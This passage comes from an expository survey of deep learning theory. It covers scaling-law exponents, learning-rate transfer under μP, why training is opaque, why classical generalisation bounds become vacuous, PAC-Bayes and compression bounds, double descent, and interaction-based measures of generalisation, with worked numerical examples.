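Some of the most useful predictions ignore the path altogether. A scaling law relates the loss that a family of networks reaches to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For P tokens of training text, a common form is

loss = L∞ + A × P^−α

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and α are constants. Engineers train several small models, fit the constants to the results and extend the curve to larger models. If α is 0.1, halving the excess loss (the part above L∞) takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. A small error in the exponent changes the prediction only modestly. With 1,000 times more data, an exponent of 0.1 leaves 50% of the excess loss and an exponent of 0.09 leaves 54%.

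Engineers have used these laws to guide the training of large models, but they fit the exponents rather than derive them. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary, superposition, and power laws in the tasks themselves. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and training method. Simon and colleagues know of no theory that robustly predicts the exponents across realistic settings.

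The nearest thing to an exception comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. They consider models limited by data rather than by size or computation, and use two properties of text:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−β.
- The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the model sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty above the floor is proportional to n^−γ.

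A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from random noise, which shrinks in proportion to P^−½ as the amount of data grows. Setting n^−β equal to P^−½ gives the longest useful context, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this length into the second property gives

α = γ/(2β)

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, α would be 0.15. Four times as much data would double the useful context and leave about 81% of the excess loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories (computer-written children's stories) and 0.265 for WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For both collections, the formula closely matched the exponents of two kinds of language model they trained from scratch.

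The formula is a real derivation because it has no constants to adjust to the scaling curve. But it assumes that models quickly learn to use the context available to them, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. They also estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context in the text would be infeasible, so an engineer would still have to train at least one good model before applying the formula. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects scaling to older statistical laws of language, such as the power law for word frequencies, but leaves the exponents' numerical values to a fuller theory.

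### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

Engineers cannot afford to try many learning rates on their largest models. They would like to find a good one on a small model and adjust it by a known rule:

η = η₀ × width^c

The exponent c comes from theory, and η₀ from experiments on the small model.

The adjustment is needed because, at the same learning rate, a gradient step can change a wider network's output more. Suppose an output layer computes a weighted sum of n activations, each 1 or −1, and the result is too low by 1. A gradient step with learning rate η moves every weight by η in the direction that raises the output, so the output rises by nη. At width 256, a learning rate of 0.001 raises it by about 0.26. At width 4,096, the same rate raises it by about 4.1, far past the target. Making the learning rate proportional to 1/n (c = −1) keeps the change the same at both widths,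 so the larger model needs a rate of about 0.00006.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this kind of reasoning to a whole network. It sets the exponents so that features change by a sensible amount however wide the network is. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment with language models in which the best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the standard settings but stayed nearly constant under μP.

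Engineers used μP successfully before they had a correct explanation of why it worked. Its theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity, which does not fully explain why learning rates carry over so well between models of practical width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in settings such as large language models. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the changes made by training similar across widths. The paper concludes that μP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start, and that engineers can largely replace it with a modified warm-up schedule.

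If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Simon and colleagues note that this rule can be predicted by treating small-batch training as a path with random noise. For training methods that adapt the step size of each parameter, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

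### Whether the order of examples makes training opaque

Training-opacity is the difficulty of saying how the data led to a network's weights. Søgaard attributes it to the order of the training examples, whereas he attributes the opacity of predictions to the network's size. He argues that even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque. Thousands or millions of examples may have changed each parameter, with some examples changing it several times, and the final values can depend on the order of the examples. Developers often do not record that order.

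The order of training examples can affect even a model with one parameter, w. Suppose w starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway to a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, w goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. But if w moves all the way to the first target and halfway to the second, it ends at 0.5 in either order, because this rule computes the average of the targets. Søgaard makes an exception for such cases. Naive Bayes is transparent in this respect because its parameters are frequencies, which are the same whatever order the examples are counted in.

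Søgaard's argument seems to depend on size after all. Anyone can follow the first rule for two examples, even though the order matters. If the developer keeps a log of the order, the rule becomes hard to follow only when there are very many examples. Søgaard also estimates that a summary must cover at least m × n² interactions for n parameters and m batches, so the work grows with the length of training. For two parameters and a million batches, that is four million interactions, nearly all of them due to the number of batches.

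A complete log would not make the outcome easy to predict either. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably made the copies end up in different low-loss regions. The researchers detected this by measuring how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. This test would also count the XOR network and its reordered version as far apart, though they compute the same function, so the researchers measured again after rearranging the units to match.

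### Three causes of learning opacity

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the initial weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the training data.

Stein and Raidl's evidence on initial weights concerns the method for choosing them rather than their exact values. Changing the width of the random distribution they are drawn from can have large effects. In one experiment they cite, a network converged with one setting and failed to converge with another. In a different experiment, the choice changed the test error by up to 12%. One reason is that small differences compound across layers. A signal that shrinks by 10% at every layer falls to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers, while one that grows by 10% at every layer increases more than a hundredfold.

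The update to each weight depends on the current values of the other weights and then affects how they change. Stein and Raidl think this feedback may be why researchers lack a manageable formula for the individual weights of realistic networks. Researchers therefore rely on experiments. However, some researchers design experiments that favour the result they hope for, or test only performance, and some published findings have not been reproducible.

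Both the content and the order of the training data affect learning. In one experiment, how well a network learned to recognise shapes depended on when the researchers switched from easy examples to harder ones. In another, a change too small for people to see in one training image altered the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have predicted by looking at the training image.

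Networks could not learn as they do without these properties, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. They think researchers often lack pragmatic understanding rather than information. Pragmatic understanding is the ability to anticipate the general effects of a choice without running the calculation, and to use that foresight to get the behaviour they want.

### Whether regularities reduce the opacity

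Their argument is strongest for individual weights. The path at the edge of stability is often chaotic, and the only way to find out where a particular weight will end up may be to train the network. But a sensitive process can still be understood in other respects. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers cannot solve for the motion of a turbulent fluid, yet they can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from the pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

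Sensitivity to initial weights is also limited. Kwok and colleagues found that it fades quickly as training proceeds and that pretrained networks are far more stable, though further training made some language models less stable. The distance between copies of a network with slightly different weights did not grow exponentially, as it would in the simplest models of chaos. Theory already helps in choosing the distribution of initial weights. In a wide layer, for example, the initial weights must be proportional to one over the square root of the width to keep the signal from vanishing or exploding.

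Feedback can even create regularities. At the edge of stability, rising sharpness makes the swings grow, which in turn reduces the sharpness. This feedback, which resembles Stein and Raidl's example of predator and prey populations, keeps the sharpness near 2/η. The central flow describes the average path without following every swing.

A law can also be simple even if it depends on the data. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent, for example, depends on the text only through two numbers. Learning-rate transfer also at least partly meets Stein and Raidl's own standard for pragmatic understanding, since engineers use it to get the behaviour they want from a model they have not yet trained.

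These successes apply less broadly than the laws of physics. Nguyen observes that most regularities in deep learning hold only within closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. The central flow describes full-batch training, Cagnetta and colleagues' formula covers models limited by data, and researchers still dispute the explanation of learning-rate transfer. Other features of training continue to surprise them, such as grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

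Whether the remaining opacity can be reduced depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run may need only the expected loss, which a fitted scaling law can often predict. A developer who wants to know whether the next bird classifier will rely on reeds needs to know which of many possible solutions training will reach, and a scaling law doesn't predict that.

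## Why generalisation is hard to explain and to measure

Many different settings of a large network's weights fit its training examples equally well, but some would fail on new examples. Engineers check their own network on a test set. A critic could therefore object that a test set already measures generalisation without any theory, so no other measure is needed.

### What a test set leaves out

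Test sets measure error well. If someone fixes a classifier before looking at the n test examples, the chance that its test error falls more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²).

This guarantee holds only if new examples come from the same source as the training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The tomato classifier from the earlier example would get every test tomato from Farm A right but a fifth of Farm B's tomatoes wrong. Most theoretical guarantees rest on the same assumption, so a better formula for the generalisation gap would not cover Farm B either.

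A test score also doesn't show why a network did well, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether the network would still do well with half the data or with more mistakes in the labels. The score is available only after training, so it can't be used to choose an architecture beforehand.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much there is to explain about generalisation. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same architectures again, with the same settings, after replacing every label with a random one. The table gives the share of photographs each network labelled correctly.

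| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Guessing would get 10% of the test photographs right, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful. They had memorised their training data, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

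Memorising training examples takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that some network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any set of outputs for n examples of d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights. The construction places the examples along a line and starts one ReLU just before each of them. Suppose three examples lie at 1, 2 and 3 and need the outputs 1, 0 and 1. ReLUs that start at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with output weights of 2, −6 and 10, give these outputs, because each ReLU adjusts the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

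The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its architecture, size and training method were the same in both runs, so none of these can explain the difference.

Engineers often add regularisers to discourage memorising. Two common ones are weight decay and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photographs. The small Inception network got 89.05% of the test photographs right with both and 85.75% with neither. Regularisers help, but most of the success on new data remains without them.

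### Why capacity bounds become vacuous

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by what a model could not have fitted. If a class of functions is too limited to fit random labels, a low training error is good evidence of a real pattern. The usual tool is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee has the form

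gap ≤ √(d/n)

where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, for which the number of parameters is a rough stand-in. For a network with 25 million parameters and 1.28 million training examples, √(d/n) is about 4.4. The guarantee is then that the gap is at most 440 percentage points, when no gap can exceed 100. Bringing the limit down to 10 points would take 2.5 billion examples.

The bound has to hold for every function in the class and every source of data, including the source with random labels, where the gap is 90 points. More careful arithmetic therefore could not bring the bound below 90 points.

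Rademacher complexity, another classical measure, is how well a class of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1, on average. For networks that can fit any such labels, it is about 1, its highest value, so it again gives no useful limit. Uniform stability measures how much replacing a single training example could change the result of training. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for both of Zhang and colleagues' runs.

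Label noise adds a further difficulty. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, but even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of the new labels. The gap between the network's training error and its error on new data is therefore at least 10 percentage points, however much training data there is, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink to zero.

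### When narrowing the class does not help

Theorists responded by applying uniform convergence only to functions that gradient descent is likely to reach, such as those with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. As the amount of training data m grew, the test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the bounds grew in proportion to about m^0.68. Ten times as much data would cut the error by 63% and multiply the bounds by nearly five. The bounds grew because they depend on the size of the weights or the distance of the weights from their starting values, both of which increased with the amount of data. This experiment used one example per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

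Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no choice of class can help. In their simplest case, each input has a signal part, which determines whether its label is +1 or −1, and a much longer noise part. The classifier's weights are the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose there are 1,000 noise dimensions for every training example. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer and the noise typically shifts the score by about 1, so the classifier misclassifies only about one in 25,000 new examples. On a training example, the noise adds another 32 because the weights include that example's own noise. If the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, that 32 is subtracted instead, the scores fall to about −28, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

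The altered set is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetrical. Uniform convergence requires a single limit on the gap that holds for every classifier the training method could produce and for all but a small share of training sets, here at most a quarter. Every possible training set has a noise-reversed twin. Breaking up every pair would mean excluding half of the training sets, so excluding at most a quarter leaves at least one pair complete. The classifier trained on one set in that pair has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the other set, so the limit has to be close to 100%, even though every classifier in the class generalises almost perfectly.

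Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on new points was small. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities add little error on new data but make the bounds useless.

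The argument covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing tools one-sided. The argument also leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit regularisers.

### Charging for the length of the description

Other bounds depend on the particular network that training found. Suppose somebody can describe that network completely in C bits, using a code they chose before seeing the data. For one classifier fixed in advance, the chance that the training error is more than ε too low is at most e^(−2nε²), as with a test set. There are at most 2^C descriptions of C bits, so the chance that any of the networks they describe is that misleading is at most 2^C × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for ε gives

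gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If C is zero, this guarantee is the same as the one for a test set. The bits weaken the guarantee to account for choosing the network after seeing the data.

For a network compressed to 100,000 bits, with a million training examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.19, or 19 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of parameters, but the compression has to be drastic. Without it, 25 million parameters stored at 32 bits each take 800 million bits, and with 1.28 million training examples the limit would be about 15, or 1,500 percentage points.

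Unlike the capacity bounds, this bound gives different results for true and random labels. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all cannot be described in many fewer bits. The limit on the gap is then about 107 points. Since the gap cannot exceed 100 points, the limit is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorised.

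PAC-Bayes (PAC for "probably approximately correct") bounds extend this idea from one network to a distribution over networks. Suppose the code treats every value of a weight between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and any value within 0.125 of the trained one works just as well. These values fill an eighth of the range, so specifying the weight well enough takes 3 bits instead of 32. In general, the bound replaces C with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of good networks departs from the one assumed before training.

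Wilson (2025) describes progress on such bounds in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. Later work by Lotfi, Marc Finzi and others gives non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters, and some recent bounds become tighter as models grow.

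Language models needed new mathematics because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples and the loss has no upper limit. The loss is infinite if a model gives the right token a probability of zero. One way to cap it is to spread a little of the probability evenly over all tokens. If a tenth is spread over 50,000 tokens, each token gets at least 1 in 500,000, and the loss can't exceed about 13. The limit on the gap has to be multiplied by roughly this maximum, so a limit of 0.19 becomes about 2.4 units of loss.

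A generalisation bound for a compressed network may not explain why the original generalises. In Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest case, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. But that bound does not explain why the original classifier also generalises with its noise weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original are nearly vacuous.

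### Putting the measures to the test

Engineers could use even a vacuous bound to rank networks if it rose and fell with the true gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks, systematically varying common training settings. Some measures looked promising, and others failed in surprising ways.

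An average over many networks can hide consistent failures. If a measure ranks pairs of networks correctly 95% of the time in four kinds of comparison and 40% of the time in a fifth, its average is 84%, even though it is worse than guessing in the fifth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues, therefore tests whether each measure works across the whole range of settings. By this standard, no existing measure did better than a coin flip. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. None was reliable for changes in width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large share of cases. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed.

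Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for changes in training that hardly affect a network's error but alter its generalisation measures. One of their main examples is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from an input to the output. One version adds these products, ignoring signs and biases. The XOR network then scores 6, because two routes have a product of 1 and two have a product of 2. The score stays at 6 under the earlier rescaling, which tripled the weights into the first hidden unit without changing the outputs. This is an advantage over simpler measures of size.

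Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise items of clothing. They used either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter.

| Training method | Learning rate | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily as the training set grows |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no steady trend |
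| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely differed between the three. After the networks had fitted all their training data, the path norm kept drifting down with SGD and up with Adam at the same learning rate.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure of generalisation ought to react to changes in the training method that alter a network's predictions, since the method influences which solution the network reaches. But they prove that in networks whose layers rescale their own activations, a growing learning rate can enormously increase the weights without affecting the predictions at any step. Generalisation is then unaffected too, so the measure should not change.

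Other measures were stable but insensitive. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors differed widely. Zhang and Louis also object to the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. In their tests, the part of the bound that depends on description length stayed almost flat as the training set grew. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network's training error was already large, and it rose towards the test error as the training set grew.

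The measure that did best in their tests uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data, and does not depend on the trained weights. It ranked the three datasets correctly, but it relies on an approximation that leaves out feature learning, and it cannot reflect any effect of the training method.

There is also reason to doubt that a perfect measure exists. A formula that uses only the training data and the trained classifier would give the same value for both tomato farms, although their gaps differ. *Fantastic generalization measures are nowhere to be found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and colleagues, proves theorems about this kind of limit. Zhang and Louis summarise them as showing that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit their data. A measure could still be accurate for the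 kinds of data that people use in practice, and Simon and colleagues note that newer theories focus more on predicting average behaviour accurately than on worst-case guarantees.

### Whether there is much of a mystery

Two phenomena have given deep learning its reputation for defying statistics. One is benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data with little harm to its accuracy on new data. The other is double descent, in which adding parameters first lowers test error and then raises it, as textbooks predict, but can lower it again once the model is large enough to fit all its training data.

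Wilson argues that neither effect is unique to neural networks or especially mysterious. Researchers described double descent as early as 1989, and simple linear models show both effects. In a linear model, having more parameters can reduce the harm done by the same noise. Suppose the model has to fit a training label that is off by 1, and that k features are present in that example. The solution with the smallest weights adds 1/k to the weight of each of those features. The prediction for a new example that shares one of them is then off by 1 if k is 1, but by only 0.001 if k is 1,000.

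Near the size at which a model can only just fit its data, there may be a single solution, however contorted. Larger models have many solutions to choose from. Wilson describes the change with effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the loss curves steeply:

effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are the curvatures, and α sets what counts as steep. With curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 and α = 1, the result is about 1.9, so only two of the three directions matter much. In Wilson's examples, this number rises until the model can fit all its data, then falls along with the test error.

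Wilson's general explanation is a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent almost anything but tends towards simple solutions. Consider fitting a curve w₁x + w₂x² exactly through a set of data points while minimising the penalty 10w₁² + 100w₂². For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the result is roughly 0.91x + 0.09x², which is nearly a straight line. If a third point is added at (2, 4), only x² fits. Wilson's polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a similar penalty, generalises well from structured data and can also fit pure noise, like the networks in the random-label experiment.

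Wilson thinks that making a neural network larger strengthens its bias towards simple solutions. As networks grow, solutions that still work after small changes to the weights take up a larger share of the possible settings, and these solutions are easier to compress. Some evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD, so the training method alone can't explain generalisation. Wilson concludes that decades-old PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds already account for generalisation in deep learning.

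Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation gets its credibility from a different result. Classical theorems show that a limited class of functions leads to a small gap, whatever the world is like. But Wilson appeals to the simplicity of individual solutions, and they know of no comparable theorem for that. This kind of simplicity depends on the language used to describe the solutions. Someone could choose in advance a code that describes a hugely complicated network in one bit, and the description-length bound would still be valid. For the bound to be small in practice, the networks that fit real data must also have short descriptions in the chosen code, and the formula does not explain why they would.

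Zhang and colleagues found that a plausible measure of simplicity, the size of a model's weights, can fail to predict how well the model generalises. They fitted a linear model to images of handwritten digits and took the solution with the smallest weights. When they preprocessed the images first, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

According to Wilson, short descriptions fit because networks tend to produce functions with low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes something), and real-world data tend to have low complexity too. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantial assumption about the world rather than an application of Occam's razor. They consider several ways to support it: the world may be simple, people may collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, or the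 assumption may hold only in some fields.

Wilson makes a strong case that deep learning does not contradict statistical theory, but the argument explains less well why a particular network generalises, since the bounds take a finished network and its compressed size as given. Wilson also writes that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale produces the preference for simplicity, and that networks remain unusual in other ways, such as learning their own features.

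### Following noise through training

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) try to explain generalisation by tracking how training affects signal and noise. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which older theories hold fixed, but they let it change and add up its effects over the whole training run. They then divide the possible patterns of error on the training examples into a signal channel, where training reduced the error, and a reservoir, where it had no effect.

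For example, suppose a training set contains the same photograph twice. The right output is 0.7, but the copies are mislabelled 1.0 and 0.8. The network has to give both copies the same output, so training settles on 0.9. The average error in the labels, 0.2, ends up in the output. The remaining error, +0.1 on one copy and −0.1 on the other, belongs to the reservoir because it pulls every weight equally in opposite directions and changes nothing.

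Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir cannot affect the output on any test example, because these errors never change a weight and training can change test outputs only by changing weights. They use this result to explain benign overfitting as noise that stays in the reservoir, where it does no harm.

This explanation can't cover networks that match every noisy label exactly. Whatever lies strictly in the reservoir remains as training error, like the 0.1 in the example. These networks have no training error left, so all the noise has gone through the signal channel.

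Litman and Guo's argument about noise in the signal channel relies on the randomness of small batches. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, while noise pushes them in varying directions. After 10,000 steps of size 1, a steady push has moved a weight by 10,000, and a random walk has typically moved it by about 100. But if the same wrong label is used repeatedly in training, the pushes it produces are no longer independent. The proof therefore assumes that replacing individual examples changes the average push along noisy directions very little. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the random-label experiment that training is not uniformly stable over many passes through the data. Uniform stability is stricter than the stability the proof assumes, but their result is a reason to check the assumption for networks that memorise.

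A further theorem shows that, for the squared-error loss, the change in the test outputs during training follows exactly from the change in the training outputs, through a matrix that depends on the path the network took. In an experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, far more than the older theories allow. The predicted changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 16.5%. Calculating the matrix requires a record of the training run, so engineers cannot use it to predict the gap before training.

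The theory also leads to a practical rule, which is to update a weight only if the examples in a batch agree well enough about the direction:

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

Here μ is the average gradient for that weight, σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples, and b is the batch size. In a batch of 101 examples with a variance of 1, an average gradient of 0.2 passes the test because its square, 0.04, is more than 0.01. An average of 0.05 fails because its square is only 0.0025.

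Litman and Guo compared versions of this rule with AdamW, a standard training method. With the rule, a small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, a task known for grokking (delayed generalisation), reached 95% accuracy on new problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 under AdamW. They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. With the rule, the model predicted the correct preferences 64.1% of the time, compared with 56.6% under AdamW. These results suggest that the rule suppresses memorising, though they don't show that the reservoir explains why ordinary networks generalise.

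Several of the theory's assumptions differ from common practice. The theorems about the reservoir and about test outputs treat training as a smooth path of infinitely small steps, but real training stops following that path once it reaches the edge of stability. The theorems also require outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, which strictly excludes ReLU networks. The exact formula for test outputs does not extend to the loss that language models use. The update rule assumes that future data come from the same source as the training data, so it would not have prepared the tomato classifier for Farm B.

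## Whether solving one source would solve the other

Neither a perfect dictionary of a network's features nor a perfect formula for its error would provide the other, but work on one problem could still solve much of the other. Quanshi Zhang's group separated semantic explanation from the study of representation capacity in earlier papers, but now tries to get both from the same calculation.

### The effects of words and patches

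The group divides an input into parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph. They run the network on every version of the input with some parts masked (replaced by a neutral value) and record one output, v, which is usually the network's confidence in the right answer. The effect of a set S of parts is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two sets. The alternating signs remove whatever smaller sets already explain.

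Suppose a network scores how favourable a review is, and a reviewer writes "not bad".

| Visible words | Output v | Effect I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "bad" | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1 + 2.0 + 0 = 2.7 |

The effects add up to 0.8, the output for the whole phrase. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives another way to calculate the joint effect. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 2.0 when "not" is masked and raises it by 0.7 when "not" is visible. The joint effect is the difference between these two changes, 2.7.

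The formula comes from game theory, where it is called the Harsanyi dividend. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) relates it to the Shapley value, a common score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Dividing each joint effect equally among its parts gives the Shapley values, which here are 1.45 for "not" and −0.65 for "bad". A reader can see that "not" reverses "bad" from the joint effect, but not from these two values.

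*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interaction effects always add up to the network's output. For every masked version of the input, the effects of the sets that are still fully visible add up to the output for that version. This follows from algebra that turns 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ effects for n parts, so it is equally true of a network with random weights. An exact match therefore does not show that a network reasons in interactions. Finding that only a few effects matter would be more informative.

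Recent papers from the group add OR interactions, which are active if at least one of their parts is visible. If "terrible" and "awful" each score −2, and the two together also score −2, the formula above gives three effects (−2, −2 and 2), but one OR interaction of −2 can replace them. The researchers choose the mixture of AND and OR interactions that minimizes the total size of all effects.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, applied this to image classifiers, a network that recognises 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. An input divided into ten parts can have 2,048 effects of the two kinds. On average, only 10 to 79 effects per input were noticeable, depending on the model, and the number did not vary much with model size. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs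 for all masked versions almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). So few effects could not reproduce 1,024 random outputs this well, so the result is informative about trained networks.

The researchers also prove that the number of noticeable effects tends to be small if the average output rises as more parts become visible and if that rise is smooth. "Not bad" breaks the first condition, because the average output falls from 0 with no words visible to −0.95 with one, then rises to 0.8 with two. Longer inputs have many more combinations to average over, and Zhang, Ren and Lou report that both conditions hold for most of the inputs they tested.

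### Interactions as a measure of generalisation

The group reasons that if a network's output is a sum of effects, the network generalises to the extent that its interactions do. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a score that compares each interaction's average strength in the training data and in the test data. The score takes the smaller and the larger of each interaction's two strengths, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If three interactions have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 in the training data and 3, 2 and 0 in the test data, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

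*Technical Report* describes a faster method for judging interactions one at a time. The researchers train a second network, the baseline, on the test data. An interaction counts as generalisable if it also has a noticeable effect in the same direction in the baseline. For example, "red feathers and long beak" would pass if it raised the score for "flamingo" in both networks. The researchers tracked interactions through training and found three phases.

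| Phase | Change in the interactions | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random interactions disappear, and the network learns a few simple ones that generalise | Falls |
| 2 | The network adds more complex interactions, which generalise less well | Falls more slowly |
| 3 | The network adds complex interactions that hardly generalise | Stops improving and may rise |

Zhang, Ren and Lou measured how well simple and complex interactions generalise. They trained one image classifier on half of a dataset and a baseline on the other half. More than 70% of the effect of single parts was generalisable, compared with 32.75% for sets of six parts. Effects that raised the score for the right answer also generalised better (42.7%) than effects that lowered it (31.6%).

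Cheng and colleagues instead divide training into two phases, the second starting when the gap between training and test loss begins to grow. In the second phase, the new interactions mostly involve a medium number of parts, which they see as a sign of noise. If noise affects all sets of parts equally, its total for each size is proportional to the number of sets of that size. Ten parts form ten sets of one, 252 sets of five and ten sets of nine, so the total is largest for medium-sized sets. When they added random noise to a trained network's weights, the new interactions had this pattern. They then divided the interactions of real networks into a noise-shaped component and one that declines as the number of parts increases, which they take to be the part that generalises. They acknowledge that this division holds only in aggregate, since an individual interaction in either component may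 or may not generalise.

An experiment in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) changed the interactions instead of only tracking them. The researchers trained small networks on tables of data, such as census records, and pushed them towards simple, medium or complex interactions. The networks with simple interactions fitted the training data less well but did better on new data. Those with complex interactions reached nearly 100% accuracy in training but did poorly on new data.

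However, simple interactions and generalisation do not always go together. Suppose a network must detect whether an odd number of ten switches is on. If "off" is the masked value and the output is 1 for odd and 0 for even, the interaction among all ten switches is −512. Any network that solves the task has this large interaction, yet it generalises perfectly. The link between simple interactions and generalisation must therefore come partly from the kinds of data people usually train networks on.

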